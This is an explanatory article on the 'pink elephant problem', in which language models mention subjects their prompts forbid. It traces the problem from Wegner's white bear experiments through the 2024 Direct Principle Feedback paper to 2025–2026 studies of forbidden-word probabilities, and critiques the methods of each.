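# The pink elephant problem: language models mentioning what they are told to avoid

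## Before 2024: the white bear experiments and early trouble with negation

The pink elephant problem is a language model's failure to avoid a subject it has been told not to mention. In the strict form of the problem, the instruction makes the model mention the subject more often than it would with no instruction. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* and illustrated it with a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities. The chatbot has no up-to-date information about universities elsewhere, so it is instructed not to mention American ones. In the bad version of the conversation, it praises Stanford and asks which undergraduate programs there appeal to the student. In the good version, it apologizes, declines to answer questions about American universities, and offers help with British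 ones.

Even the good reply contains the words "American Universities". A program that searches transcripts for the phrase would mark that reply as a failure, but most human readers probably would not. Anyone measuring the problem has to decide beforehand what counts as a mention.

### The white bear

Castricato and colleagues borrowed the name from psychology, where the "Pink Elephant effect" means that trying to avoid a thought tends to bring it to mind. The original experiments used a white bear, the animal with which Dostoevsky had posed the same puzzle in 1863, as Harvard University's *Thought Suppression* notes.

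In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues put each of 34 undergraduates alone in a room with a tape recorder and a bell. The students said aloud whatever came to mind during five-minute periods. They were told to try not to think of a white bear in one period and to try to think of one in another. In both, they rang the bell whenever the bear came to mind. Half the students were told to avoid the thought first, and the other half were told to think of the bear first.

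Telling students not to think of the bear reduced their thoughts of it but did not eliminate them. Counting bell rings and spoken mentions together, students averaged 6.78 thoughts of the bear while suppressing it, more than one a minute, and 19.22 while trying to think of it. During suppression, thoughts of the bear tended to return when a student finished another thought and fell silent. Oddly, students who suppressed the bear first reported about 22 thoughts of it when later told to think of it, against about 16 for students who started with that task. Psychologists call this later increase the rebound effect.

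Wegner and colleagues explained this by noting that the instruction "not a white bear" gives people nothing else to think about. A student looks at the light switch, gets bored, tries to recall the task, and thinks of the bear again. Meanwhile, the light switch and everything else in the room become faintly associated with the bear and later serve as reminders of it. If that is right, a single fixed distraction should leave fewer reminders. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. That group later reported about 21 thoughts of the bear, compared with about 34 for students who had suppressed it without the Volkswagen. Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably help during the suppression period itself.

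Wegner later proposed a more general account, ironic process theory, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). On this theory, mental control depends on two processes. An operating process makes an effort to find thoughts that fit the goal, which in the experiments means anything other than the bear. A monitoring process checks whether that effort is still needed by searching for thoughts of the bear. The monitor needs little mental capacity, so stress, time pressure or a second task weakens the operating process but leaves the monitor running, and the unwanted thought comes to mind more easily. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, applied the theory to speech and action, proposing that monitoring usually prevents the worst slip but makes it more likely under mental load.

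In humans, the effect depends on mental load, as the theory predicts, and is smaller than its fame suggests. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Positive values meant that suppressors thought of the target more than people who were deliberately concentrating on it. With no extra mental load, the effect during suppression was −1.38, so suppression worked well. With a load, such as a string of digits to memorize, it was +0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61), so suppression backfired. The later rebound was only 0.19, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for the bias of small studies toward striking results, though Wang and colleagues doubt that the correction is reliable when studies differ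 this much. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, criticizes the whole literature more harshly, calling its results highly inconsistent and heavily shaped by experimental artifact.

The white bear experiment is only a loose analogy for chatbots. A chatbot has trouble while the prohibition is in force, whereas the surge in the 1987 experiment came after the ban had ended. The closer human parallel is Wang and colleagues' finding that suppression can backfire under load. But they compared people suppressing the thought with people concentrating on it, and deliberately excluded studies that offered only a group thinking freely, which is the equivalent of a chatbot with no prohibition. For language models, "rebound" therefore means more mentions, or a higher probability of the word, with the prohibition than without it.

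### Why a word in the prompt becomes likelier

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov estimated such probabilities by counting how often one token followed another in a long text, as *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) recounts. Modern models compute them with large neural networks, using much more of the preceding text. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

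The prompt is the text that the model starts from. In a deployed chatbot, it usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. Models follow instructions as well as they do largely because of instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and suitable responses. But an instruction in a prompt is still text, so it can only shift the probabilities of words and can't delete a word from the model's vocabulary.

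One of those shifts goes the wrong way. Niu and colleagues, in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), gave five models (GPT-2 XL and four of Meta's Llama models) a question with some other text in front of it, and recorded how the probability of a token from that text changed. It rose significantly. It rose even when the text consisted of tokens drawn at random from a standard collection of English, so relevance was not necessary, although false statements phrased like the question had a much larger effect. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the effect into a formula. For a word w, a query q and a context c that contains w, the effect is

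Δ = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

that is, the log-probability of the word with the context minus its log-probability without it. If the context lifts a word from 2% to 4%, Δ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The hypothesis is that Δ is positive on average, over many pairs of contexts and queries, which leaves room for particular contexts that push a word down.

A prompt that forbids a word or phrase by name has to include it. For example, "Do not bring up American universities" puts "American universities" into the prompt. The presence of the phrase tends to raise its probability in the output, an effect called priming, while "do not" should lower it. The output reflects the combined effect.

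### Three prompts

Separating the two parts takes three versions of the prompt. For the university adviser they might read as follows:

- **Subject absent:** You answer questions about British universities.
- **Subject mentioned:** You answer questions about British universities. Some of the students have friends at American universities.
- **Subject forbidden:** You answer questions about British universities. Do not bring up American universities.

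The base rate is how often a model mentions a subject that is absent from the prompt. Comparing it with the rate when the prompt forbids the subject shows whether there is rebound. Comparing the rate when the subject is forbidden with the rate when it is mentioned but not forbidden shows whether the "not" has any effect. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they can differ in direction, because forbidding a subject can produce more mentions than leaving it out but fewer than mentioning it without the "not".

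Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser brings up American universities in 30% of conversations when the prompt doesn't mention them and in 45% when it merely mentions them. The table shows three possible results for the prohibition.

| Mentions when forbidden (invented) | Against absent (30%) | Against mentioned (45%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 points | −35 points | Partial compliance |
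| 30% | no change | −15 points | No net effect |
| 36% | +6 points | −9 points | Rebound |

If the chatbot breaks its rule in 10% of conversations, the deployer may still find that unacceptable, but the prohibition has cut mentions by two thirds. That is a failure of compliance and the opposite of rebound. At 30%, the instruction appears to have no effect because the "not" has removed the same 15 points that the mention added. At 36%, the deployer would have done better to write nothing, because the "not" still reduces mentions but by less than the mention increases them.

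A different rate for the bare mention would change the diagnosis. If a bare mention also produced 36%, the "not" would have no effect, and the model would be treating the ban as a mention. If a bare mention produced 32%, the ban would be worse than the mention, and priming from the mention alone could not explain all of the rebound. Only that last pattern would look much like Wegner's theory, in which the effort to avoid something causes the rebound.

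The sentence that mentions the subject should match the one that forbids it in length and position, and it should not encourage the model to bring the subject up, because that would inflate the 45%. The sample also has to be large. With 100 independent conversations per prompt, a gap between 30% and 36% is smaller than one standard error and could easily be chance, while with 2,000 per prompt it is about four standard errors.

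### Negation before 2024

Researchers had reasons to doubt that language models handle "not" correctly well before anyone measured prohibitions this way. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word, on sentences from a 1983 study of human brain responses. One pair was "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", with "bird" and "tree" as the candidate endings. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones. For "A robin is not a ...", the larger model's top guesses were "robin" and "bird".

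People do this too, to some extent. In the 1983 study, an early electrical brain response also favored "bird" after "a robin is not a", even though people judge the sentence false once they have time to think. BERT did far better on sentences that somebody might actually say. For negative sentences like "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", the larger model preferred the true ending in every case, though the set was very small. Ettinger suspected that such statements were more common in the training data. A model trained to predict words will use whatever cues predict them best, and "not" is often a weak cue to the next word.

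Making models larger did not fix their trouble with negation, at least at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models that write from left to right, as chatbots do, on 3,360 negated facts such as "ibuprofen isn't a type of ...". They measured how much of the probability on a model's top predictions fell on listed wrong answers like "painkiller", so a lower score is better. Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did best. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 0.083, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was slightly worse at 0.195.

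Errors rose sharply when Truong and colleagues put the true statement before the negated one ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ..."). They rose further when the researchers replaced "expectorant" with a placeholder. This suggests that the models were repeating the earlier sentence, another case of priming.

Instruction tuning did help when the task was to reason about a negated sentence rather than complete one. On one set of such questions, GPT-3 was right 52.5% of the time and InstructGPT 76.7%. Truong and colleagues also found that ChatGPT handled difficult examples well, and they warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models. The tendency of larger models to do worse is probably specific to the models of that period, although researchers in 2026 still found that models often repeated an answer when negation was added.

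These negation tests differ from the pink elephant problem because they involve denying a fact, not forbidding a word. Completing "a robin is not a" with "bird" makes a false sentence, whereas "a robin is a bird" is true but breaks an instruction not to mention birds. A model could complete every robin sentence correctly and still recommend Stanford when told not to. The errors can also have different causes. Ettinger's prompt doesn't contain the word "bird", so BERT's mistake comes from the association between robins and birds, while a prohibition contains the unwanted word.

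Among these studies, *Revealing the Unwritten* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2023) was the first to look directly at a forbidden word, though only in a single demonstration. The researchers built a tool that displays a model's several most probable continuations, whereas a chatbot shows only the selected one. They asked RedPajama, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which red berries grow on small green bushes. Its top three candidates included cranberries and strawberries but not raspberries. When they added "Do not use the word 'raspberries'" to the same prompt, raspberries became the most probable answer.

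This is rebound in the strict sense, because the word was more likely when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it, but the evidence is one question to one small model. Spinner and colleagues also concluded that the model ignores the negation. Testing that would require a prompt that mentions raspberries without forbidding them, and they report no such prompt. The "do not" may have lowered the word's probability somewhat and still left it the most likely word.

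## February 2024: the paper that named the problem and trained a model against it

In a paper posted on 12 February 2024, Castricato and colleagues tested four models on a few thousand conversations, then trained two of them to do better.

Castricato and colleagues wanted one model that would avoid whatever subject its system prompt named, including subjects that had never come up in training. Techniques for editing or erasing a model's knowledge already existed, but a developer had to know the subject in advance and repeat the work for each new one. Training a separate model for every forbidden subject would have cost too much. The researchers compare their goal to instruction tuning, which replaced separate models for separate tasks.

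In the paper's version of the task, the system prompt names a subject to avoid (the Pink Elephant) and a related subject to discuss instead (the Grey Elephant). For the university adviser, these are American and British universities. The alternative subject is a bit like Wegner's red Volkswagen, and it could account for part of any drop in mentions.

### Building the conversations

The training data had to contain pairs of nearly identical conversations, one in which a chatbot brings up the Pink Elephant and one in which it doesn't. The researchers generated these pairs with other language models.

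GPT-4 first listed 200 everyday topics, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones, such as the legal system of extraterrestrial life. GPT-4 then produced about 2,500 pairs of things and their main alternatives or competitors, which the researchers checked by hand. The pairs included Nike and Adidas, the Taj Mahal and the Ellora Caves, Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X, and fixed costs and variable costs. The two items in a pair had to be close enough for talk of one to lead naturally to the other, but different enough for a non-expert to tell them apart.

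StableBeluga2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the conversations. At first it couldn't write fluent conversations that ended on the Pink Elephant, so the researchers had it write a plan first. In one plan, the Pink Elephant is live orchestral performance and the Grey Elephant is a synthesized music concert. The conversation starts with the user's taste in music, moves on to live concerts and "crossover concerts", and ends with the chatbot recommending a live orchestra.

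The same model then criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the Pink Elephant and steer back to the Grey one. When the researchers left the plan in view during this step, the model tended not to remove the Pink Elephant, so they took the plan away. The pink elephant problem may explain this too, but the plan also told the model to recommend the Pink Elephant, so this isn't clean evidence that the mention alone caused the failure.

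Finally, the researchers cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the Pink Elephant. They discarded any conversation in which the chatbot still mentioned it too early, the original last reply didn't mention the Pink Elephant, or the revised reply still did. To catch near matches as well as exact ones, they compared both spellings and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

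That left 162,000 conversations. The researchers put 96% of the pairs into training and 2% each into validation and test sets, with no pair in more than one set, so memorizing a list of subjects to avoid would not help a model on the test. The final dataset took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and prototyping took at least ten times as much.

### Direct Principle Feedback

The training method, Direct Principle Feedback (DPF), is a shortened form of Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI has four steps:

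1. Fine-tune a model on examples of helpful answers.
2. Have a model criticize and revise answers according to written principles, and fine-tune a new model on the revisions.
3. Sample several answers from the new model, and have a person or an AI rank them.
4. Train the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers.

Other researchers had already simplified this by skipping the revisions and ranking a model's ordinary answers. That works for general chat quality, but it gives little control over how two answers differ. Two sampled replies about running shoes may differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in whether they mention Adidas. DPF keeps the revisions but needs no ranking, because it treats the revision as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The two answers differ mainly in the behavior the researchers want to teach.

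The pairs then go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on preferences without first building a separate model to score answers. Castricato and colleagues don't print the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, do. With the symbols renamed to fit DPF, it is

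L = −log σ( β × [ log( P(r | x) / P₀(r | x) ) − log( P(o | x) / P₀(o | x) ) ] )

Here x is the system prompt and the conversation so far, r is the revised reply and o is the original reply. P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and P₀ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the researchers choose.

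Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the revision twice as likely and the original half as likely. The difference in the square brackets is now log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.5, the value the researchers used, σ gives two thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the same change would lower the loss only to about 0.63. A larger β makes the loss flatten out after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to what it was before training. The researchers chose a fairly large β because they wanted the model to behave as before except when its system prompt forbade something.

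The forbidden subject changes from pair to pair, and the system prompt names it each time. So the most useful pattern for the model to learn is that the preferred reply doesn't mention the subject the prompt forbids.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred reply less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to write replies like the revisions.

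Castricato and colleagues applied DPF to OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B, instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the validation set, the 7B model avoided the Pink Elephant in 65.6% of conversations before training, 80.2% after one pass through the data and 82.8% after three. The researchers kept the one-pass models.

### The results

For each test conversation, a model wrote a new final reply under each of two system prompts. One forbade the Pink Elephant and pointed to the Grey one, and the other did not mention the Pink Elephant. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply mentioned the Pink Elephant. The table gives the share of replies that did.

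| Model | No prohibition | With prohibition | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.03 ± 0.013 |
| OpenHermes-7B with DPF | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 ± 0.012 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.013 |
| OpenHermes-13B with DPF | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 ± 0.012 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 ± 0.013 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 ± 0.013 |

The table's caption describes its figures as mentions, but the paper's text defines the "With Prompt" column as the share of conversations in which the model avoided the subject. The caption must be correct, because the text's definition would make GPT-4 the worst model in the table, with a 13% success rate. The text also defines the last column as the share of conversations in which the prohibition changed the model's behavior, but the numbers are the difference between the other two columns. The zero for OpenHermes-13B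 could therefore mean that the prohibition changed nothing, or that it removed the subject from some conversations and introduced it into as many others.

On this test, the training halved how often the 7B model mentioned what it was told to avoid, and cut the 13B model's mentions by slightly more than half. The claim that the 13B model performs as well as GPT-4 is fair, because a gap of 0.02 is within the noise. The 7B model's gap of 0.04 from GPT-4 is probably real. Both trained models easily beat Llama-2-13B-Chat.

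The unchanged base rates also show that the models didn't learn to avoid the Pink Elephant when nobody had forbidden it. Models are known to over-apply this sort of instruction. *RLVF* (2024) deals with feedback such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss, and finds that putting the request in the prompt leads models to apply it where it doesn't belong. The DPF test covers only part of this risk, since it doesn't measure whether a model told to avoid Adidas also stops mentioning Puma.

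The training barely changed the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat scored out of 10, the 7B model rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model fell from 6.28 to 6.09. On a set of standard knowledge and reasoning tests, the 7B model's average rose from 57.40 to 58.12 and the 13B model's from 61.36 to 61.75.

### How much rebound the table contains

Castricato and colleagues present rebound as a general tendency of language models in their introduction, but their table shows it in only one of the four models they had not trained themselves. The prohibition raised mentions by 3 points in OpenHermes-7B, left them level in OpenHermes-13B, and cut them by about a quarter in Llama-2-13B-Chat and about 60% in GPT-4.

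The prohibition helped Llama-2-13B-Chat but not OpenHermes-13B, although both models descend from Llama 2 and have the same number of parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and the training each model received afterwards is a more likely cause.

Even the one case of rebound is uncertain. The researchers don't say what the ± figures mean, but their size is consistent with one standard error for this test set. If so, the rise in OpenHermes-7B is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The test set also draws on only about 50 pairs (2% of 2,500), so a few unusual ones could shift the result, and error bars that treat every conversation as independent would not reflect this. But each model was tested on the same conversations under both prompts, which should make the comparison more precise than the error bars suggest.

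The grading is another weak point when the gap is this small. Two of the paper's authors labeled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's labels matched one author's on 98.5% of the replies and the other's on 94.5%, and the two authors' labels matched on 95.5%. That agreement is high enough to detect the large effects of training, but none of the 200 replies came from the untrained OpenHermes-7B, the only model that showed rebound.

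GPT-4 also had to flag "any direct or indirect mention", so it may have counted polite refusals like the university adviser's. The researchers praise a similar refusal, in which a trained model apologizes for not being an expert in photography and offers tips on still life painting. Such refusals should be much more common when a prohibition is in force, so counting them would raise the second column but not the first. The paper doesn't say how many of the mentions were refusals, so some of the 3-point rise could come from them. The rise may also include real violations, because the researchers saw untrained models answer the question in full before apologizing that they weren't allowed to discuss the subject.

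The test conversations could also have hidden some rebound. In some of them, the user asks directly about the Pink Elephant, so the name appears in the conversation even when the system prompt leaves it out. If priming drives rebound, the prohibition would add less priming in those cases. The researchers also didn't test mentioning the name without prohibiting it, so the flat result for OpenHermes-13B can't show whether the "not" had any effect.

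These direct questions also help to explain why every base rate is about a third, since the researchers built the conversations to lead to the Pink Elephant. A deployed adviser whose users rarely think about Stanford would have a much lower base rate.

### Limits

Castricato and colleagues leave open whether the training carries over to a ban on a whole category, or on two or more things at once. Their opening example, a ban on all American universities, is arguably a ban on a category. They acknowledge that the method could make censorship easier, but they think the benefit of letting more people set their own rules outweighs that risk.

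The pairs in the artificial test are new, but StableBeluga2 wrote the conversations by the same procedure as the training data, so the trained models may have picked up cues from that procedure that real users wouldn't supply. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) gives a reason to worry about this. It fine-tuned models on synthetic conversations to stay on an assigned topic, then tried them on a smaller and harder test set. All the models did worse there, although the fine-tuned ones kept a large lead. DPF had no second test of that kind. Its test also scores only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't measure how the models respond when a user keeps asking.

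### What became of the method

The method of training on replies from before and after a revision has lasted better than its name, DPF. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, which Castricato and colleagues cite as concurrent work, used DPO on the same kind of pair while reproducing Constitutional AI with open models. At least one later experiment, *contextual constitutional ai*, credits the Hugging Face recipe for its pairs.

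The name does appear in *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), a July 2024 dataset for studying how models can serve people with different values. GPT-4 answered a question, then rewrote its answer to suit one of 1,586 invented people. This produced 317,200 pairs of replies, with the rewrite as the preferred reply in each. A model playing the invented person chose the rewrite over the original 96% of the time. The researchers say they chose DPF because it tends to outperform Constitutional AI, but the February paper did not compare the two.

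The best evidence on the recipe comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who don't mention DPF. They had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise 32,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained that model on the pairs. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, so the results concern general quality rather than prohibitions. The best version of the model gained 7.65 points with a loss that separately raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the original, compared with 0.55 for the best version trained with plain DPO. On a later edition of the benchmark, the gains were much closer, at 5.95 and 5.05. When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers from scratch instead of revising, even the best DPO version lost 5 points on the first edition. This supports the central idea of DPF, that a revision gives a clearer training signal than an unrelated better answer,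 but also suggests that DPO may not be the best way to use the pairs.

*PopAlign* (2024) includes the same kind of pair as one of several ways to build training data, under the name "Refine Contrast". By August 2026 the method had been used on large models under the name "Constitutional DPO". *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters used it to change the values that open-weight Qwen models express on contested political and historical subjects. Experts and other models revised the original answers to fit a written constitution, and a filter removed machine-written revisions that refused or deflected. The pairs therefore taught a model to answer, whereas Castricato and colleagues had used them to teach a model to steer away from a subject on request. Thomson Reuters also fixed the preference during training instead of leaving it to whoever writes the system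 prompt.

None of these later projects trains a model to avoid a subject named in its prompt. *Don't Say It!* (2026) does not either. It has language models play the word game Taboo, and compares prohibiting words in the prompt with blocking them during generation and with altering the model's internal representations.

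## 2025 and 2026: when forbidding a word makes it likelier

Castricato and colleagues counted mentions in finished replies and found a small rebound in only one of the four models they hadn't trained. In 2025 and 2026, two studies instead measured the probability of the forbidden word itself, using open models whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. Both described prohibitions as backfiring, but their measurements only partly support this.

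### A prohibition followed by filler

In people, trying to suppress a thought backfires mainly under mental load. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in language models, using distracting text as the load. They built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts that each give a topic, forbid a word, and then add between 0 and 1,024 tokens of filler. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and the filler is about cows and pigs. Some fillers were related to the topic, some were grammatical but nearly empty of content, and some restated the surrounding text. The researchers recorded the probability that the next token after the filler would be the forbidden word. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

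Their main measure is the surprisal difference:

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − μ

X is the forbidden word, and ℓ is the filler's length as a rank from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). The baseline μ is the average of log₂ p(X) over the prompts with the longest 5% of fillers. The result is in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability.

Mann and colleagues call a positive value ironic rebound, reasoning that the instruction's influence has mostly worn off by the end of a long filler. But the baseline prompts still contain the prohibition and the forbidden word, only further back. A positive value therefore shows that the word is more likely soon after the prohibition than long after it, but not that it is more likely than it would have been with no prohibition.

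Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sheep" has a probability of 1/64 right after the prohibition and 1/1,024 after the longest filler. The surprisal difference is +4 bits. Suppose also that the same prompt without the prohibition gives "sheep" a probability of 1/32. The prohibition has then halved the word's probability, but the measure still shows 4 bits of rebound.

The second measure, the suppression score, makes the right comparison:

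S(L) = average of [ log p(X | no prohibition, L) − log p(X | prohibition, L) ]

Both prompts have filler of the same length L, and a negative score means rebound in the strict sense. In the invented example, the score would be +1 in base 2, which correctly indicates suppression. Mann and colleagues define this score but report no values for it. The tables in their appendix cover only the surprisal difference, and the abstract of the later Cognitive Science Society version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* gives the same findings without numbers.

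Measured by surprisal difference, related filler produced the strongest effect and restatements the weakest. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since the two highest averages came from Bloom-560M and GPT-NeoX-20B, which is about 36 times larger. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect, and sometimes a negative one. The researchers suggest that its training on synthetic data might be responsible, but they didn't test this.

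Ordinary priming could explain much of this. Mann and colleagues write that the effect intensifies with longer filler, but the results in their appendix mostly show the opposite. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler type, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the fillers. Priming that fades with distance would produce the same pattern. Related filler could also raise the probability of "sheep" by itself, because text about cows and pigs makes the names of other farm animals more likely.

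The researchers also looked for the parts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that cause the effect. The model has 32 layers and more than 1,000 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's score changed. Most heads made almost no difference, while 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The heads that suppressed the word most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that amplified it most were around layers 12 to 17.

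This is decent evidence that some heads make the forbidden word more likely and others make it less likely. But the researchers report no comparable test on prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, so the amplifying heads may just copy recent words in general.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did compare prompts with and without a prohibition, though in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana posted the study in January 2026 and a heavily corrected version in November. Unless noted, the figures here come from the corrected version.

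The study uses 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ____". The prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense statements and stranger invented sentences. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the expected word ("bush" in the example above). With the instruction, Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in all.

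Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the probability that the model would answer with the word if it were not forbidden:

P₀ = Σₛ Πᵢ P(sᵢ | prompt, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the ways s of writing the word, such as "bush", "Bush" and "BUSH". For each one, the product multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, since a long word may take several. Rana also computed P₁, the same probability with the prohibition in the prompt. Rebound in the strict sense means P₁ is greater than P₀.

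The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often the model broke the rule. Rana fitted this curve to the samples:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The function σ, also used in the DPF loss, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At P₀ = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is about −2.67, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. At P₀ = 0.9, the sum is about −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

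| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Although the violation rate rises with the base rate, the prohibition made the word less likely in every row except the first, which is the opposite of rebound. In those rows, the violation rate is below the lowest base rate in the row's range. The reduction was largest in the bottom row, which also had the highest violation rate. There, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without the prohibition, and it used the word 44% of the time with it.

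The first row is harder to interpret, because 5.4% could be above or below the base rate. Rana's figures for the change in probability settle the matter. They are split between failures, where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, and successes, where it didn't. At high pressure, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in 465 successes and 0.19 in 438 failures. At low pressure, it lowered the probability by 0.02 in 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in 62 failures. Weighting each group by its size gives the overall effect (this arithmetic is not Rana's own):

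- **High pressure (0.8 to 1):** (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56, a large fall.
- **Low pressure (0 to 0.2):** (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) / 1,004 ≈ −0.007, a very small rise.

Because the inputs are rounded, the low-pressure rise could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.012. That is technically rebound, but it's too small to matter on average. Some individual changes were large, though. In most low-pressure prompts the word was already unlikely, so forbidding it could barely lower its probability, but in a few the prohibition seems to have caused the word to appear in the answer.

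The rise of 0.41 in those few shouldn't be taken as typical. A low-pressure prompt can count as a failure only if the word ends up very likely, so selecting the failures also selects the biggest rises. Rana acknowledges this problem, which comes from comparing groups defined by their outcome. The overall averages avoid it because they include every prompt in the range.

Across the whole dataset, the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Together these are roughly 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%, and the model still complied in more than half of those 410. Some of the increases may be numerical noise, because running the same prompt in a different batch changed its probabilities by a median of 0.003.

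The low-pressure result is probably more relevant to someone deploying a chatbot. The university adviser would rarely bring up Stanford unprompted, so a prohibition would help little there and could backfire. But one-word answers from a 7-billion-parameter model are very different from a conversation, and a user who asks about Stanford immediately raises the pressure.

### What the correction changed

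In the January version, Rana made a much more dramatic claim, attributing 87.5% of failures to priming because in those cases the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". Attention here means the weight the model's calculation places on each earlier token.

In the first version, Rana didn't check how often the same pattern appeared when the model obeyed. In the corrected version, it appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. Rana withdrew the claim, since a pattern slightly more common in successes can't explain the failures. The rise in the word's own probability passed the same check, because it was about twice as common in failures as in successes.

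The corrected version classifies the failures differently. In 27% of them, the prohibition raised the word's probability. In 40%, it lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to prevent the failure. The remaining third showed little change in either direction. Rana still calls the 27% "priming". That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require testing prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, which the study didn't do.

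Several of the other errors were serious. The original measure of semantic pressure counted overlapping spellings more than once and then capped the total at 1. Rana had not applied the chat formatting that the model expects or the filter meant to exclude low-pressure prompts. The confidence intervals treated repeated samples from one prompt as separate prompts, which made the results look more certain than they were. An experiment on the model's internal states reused a state that earlier steps had altered. When Rana reran everything with corrected code, the basic relationship between pressure and violations held up, but the curve was somewhat steeper and violation rates were lower.

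### Where the prohibition takes effect

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the prompt, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a raw score, or logit, for every token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

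Rana calculated how much each component added to the forbidden word's logit. On high-pressure prompts with a prohibition, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. The last attention component subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward gap matters more, since adding 2.8 logits multiplies a word's odds by about 16 with everything else equal. Without the prohibition, this measure was nearly identical for the two sets of prompts, so the gap reflects how the model handled the prohibition.

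To test for causes, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. Rana ran a prompt with its prohibition, but swapped in the residual stream from the run without one, at a single layer and at the position where the answer begins. If the word becomes more likely after the swap, the replaced state must have been making it less likely.

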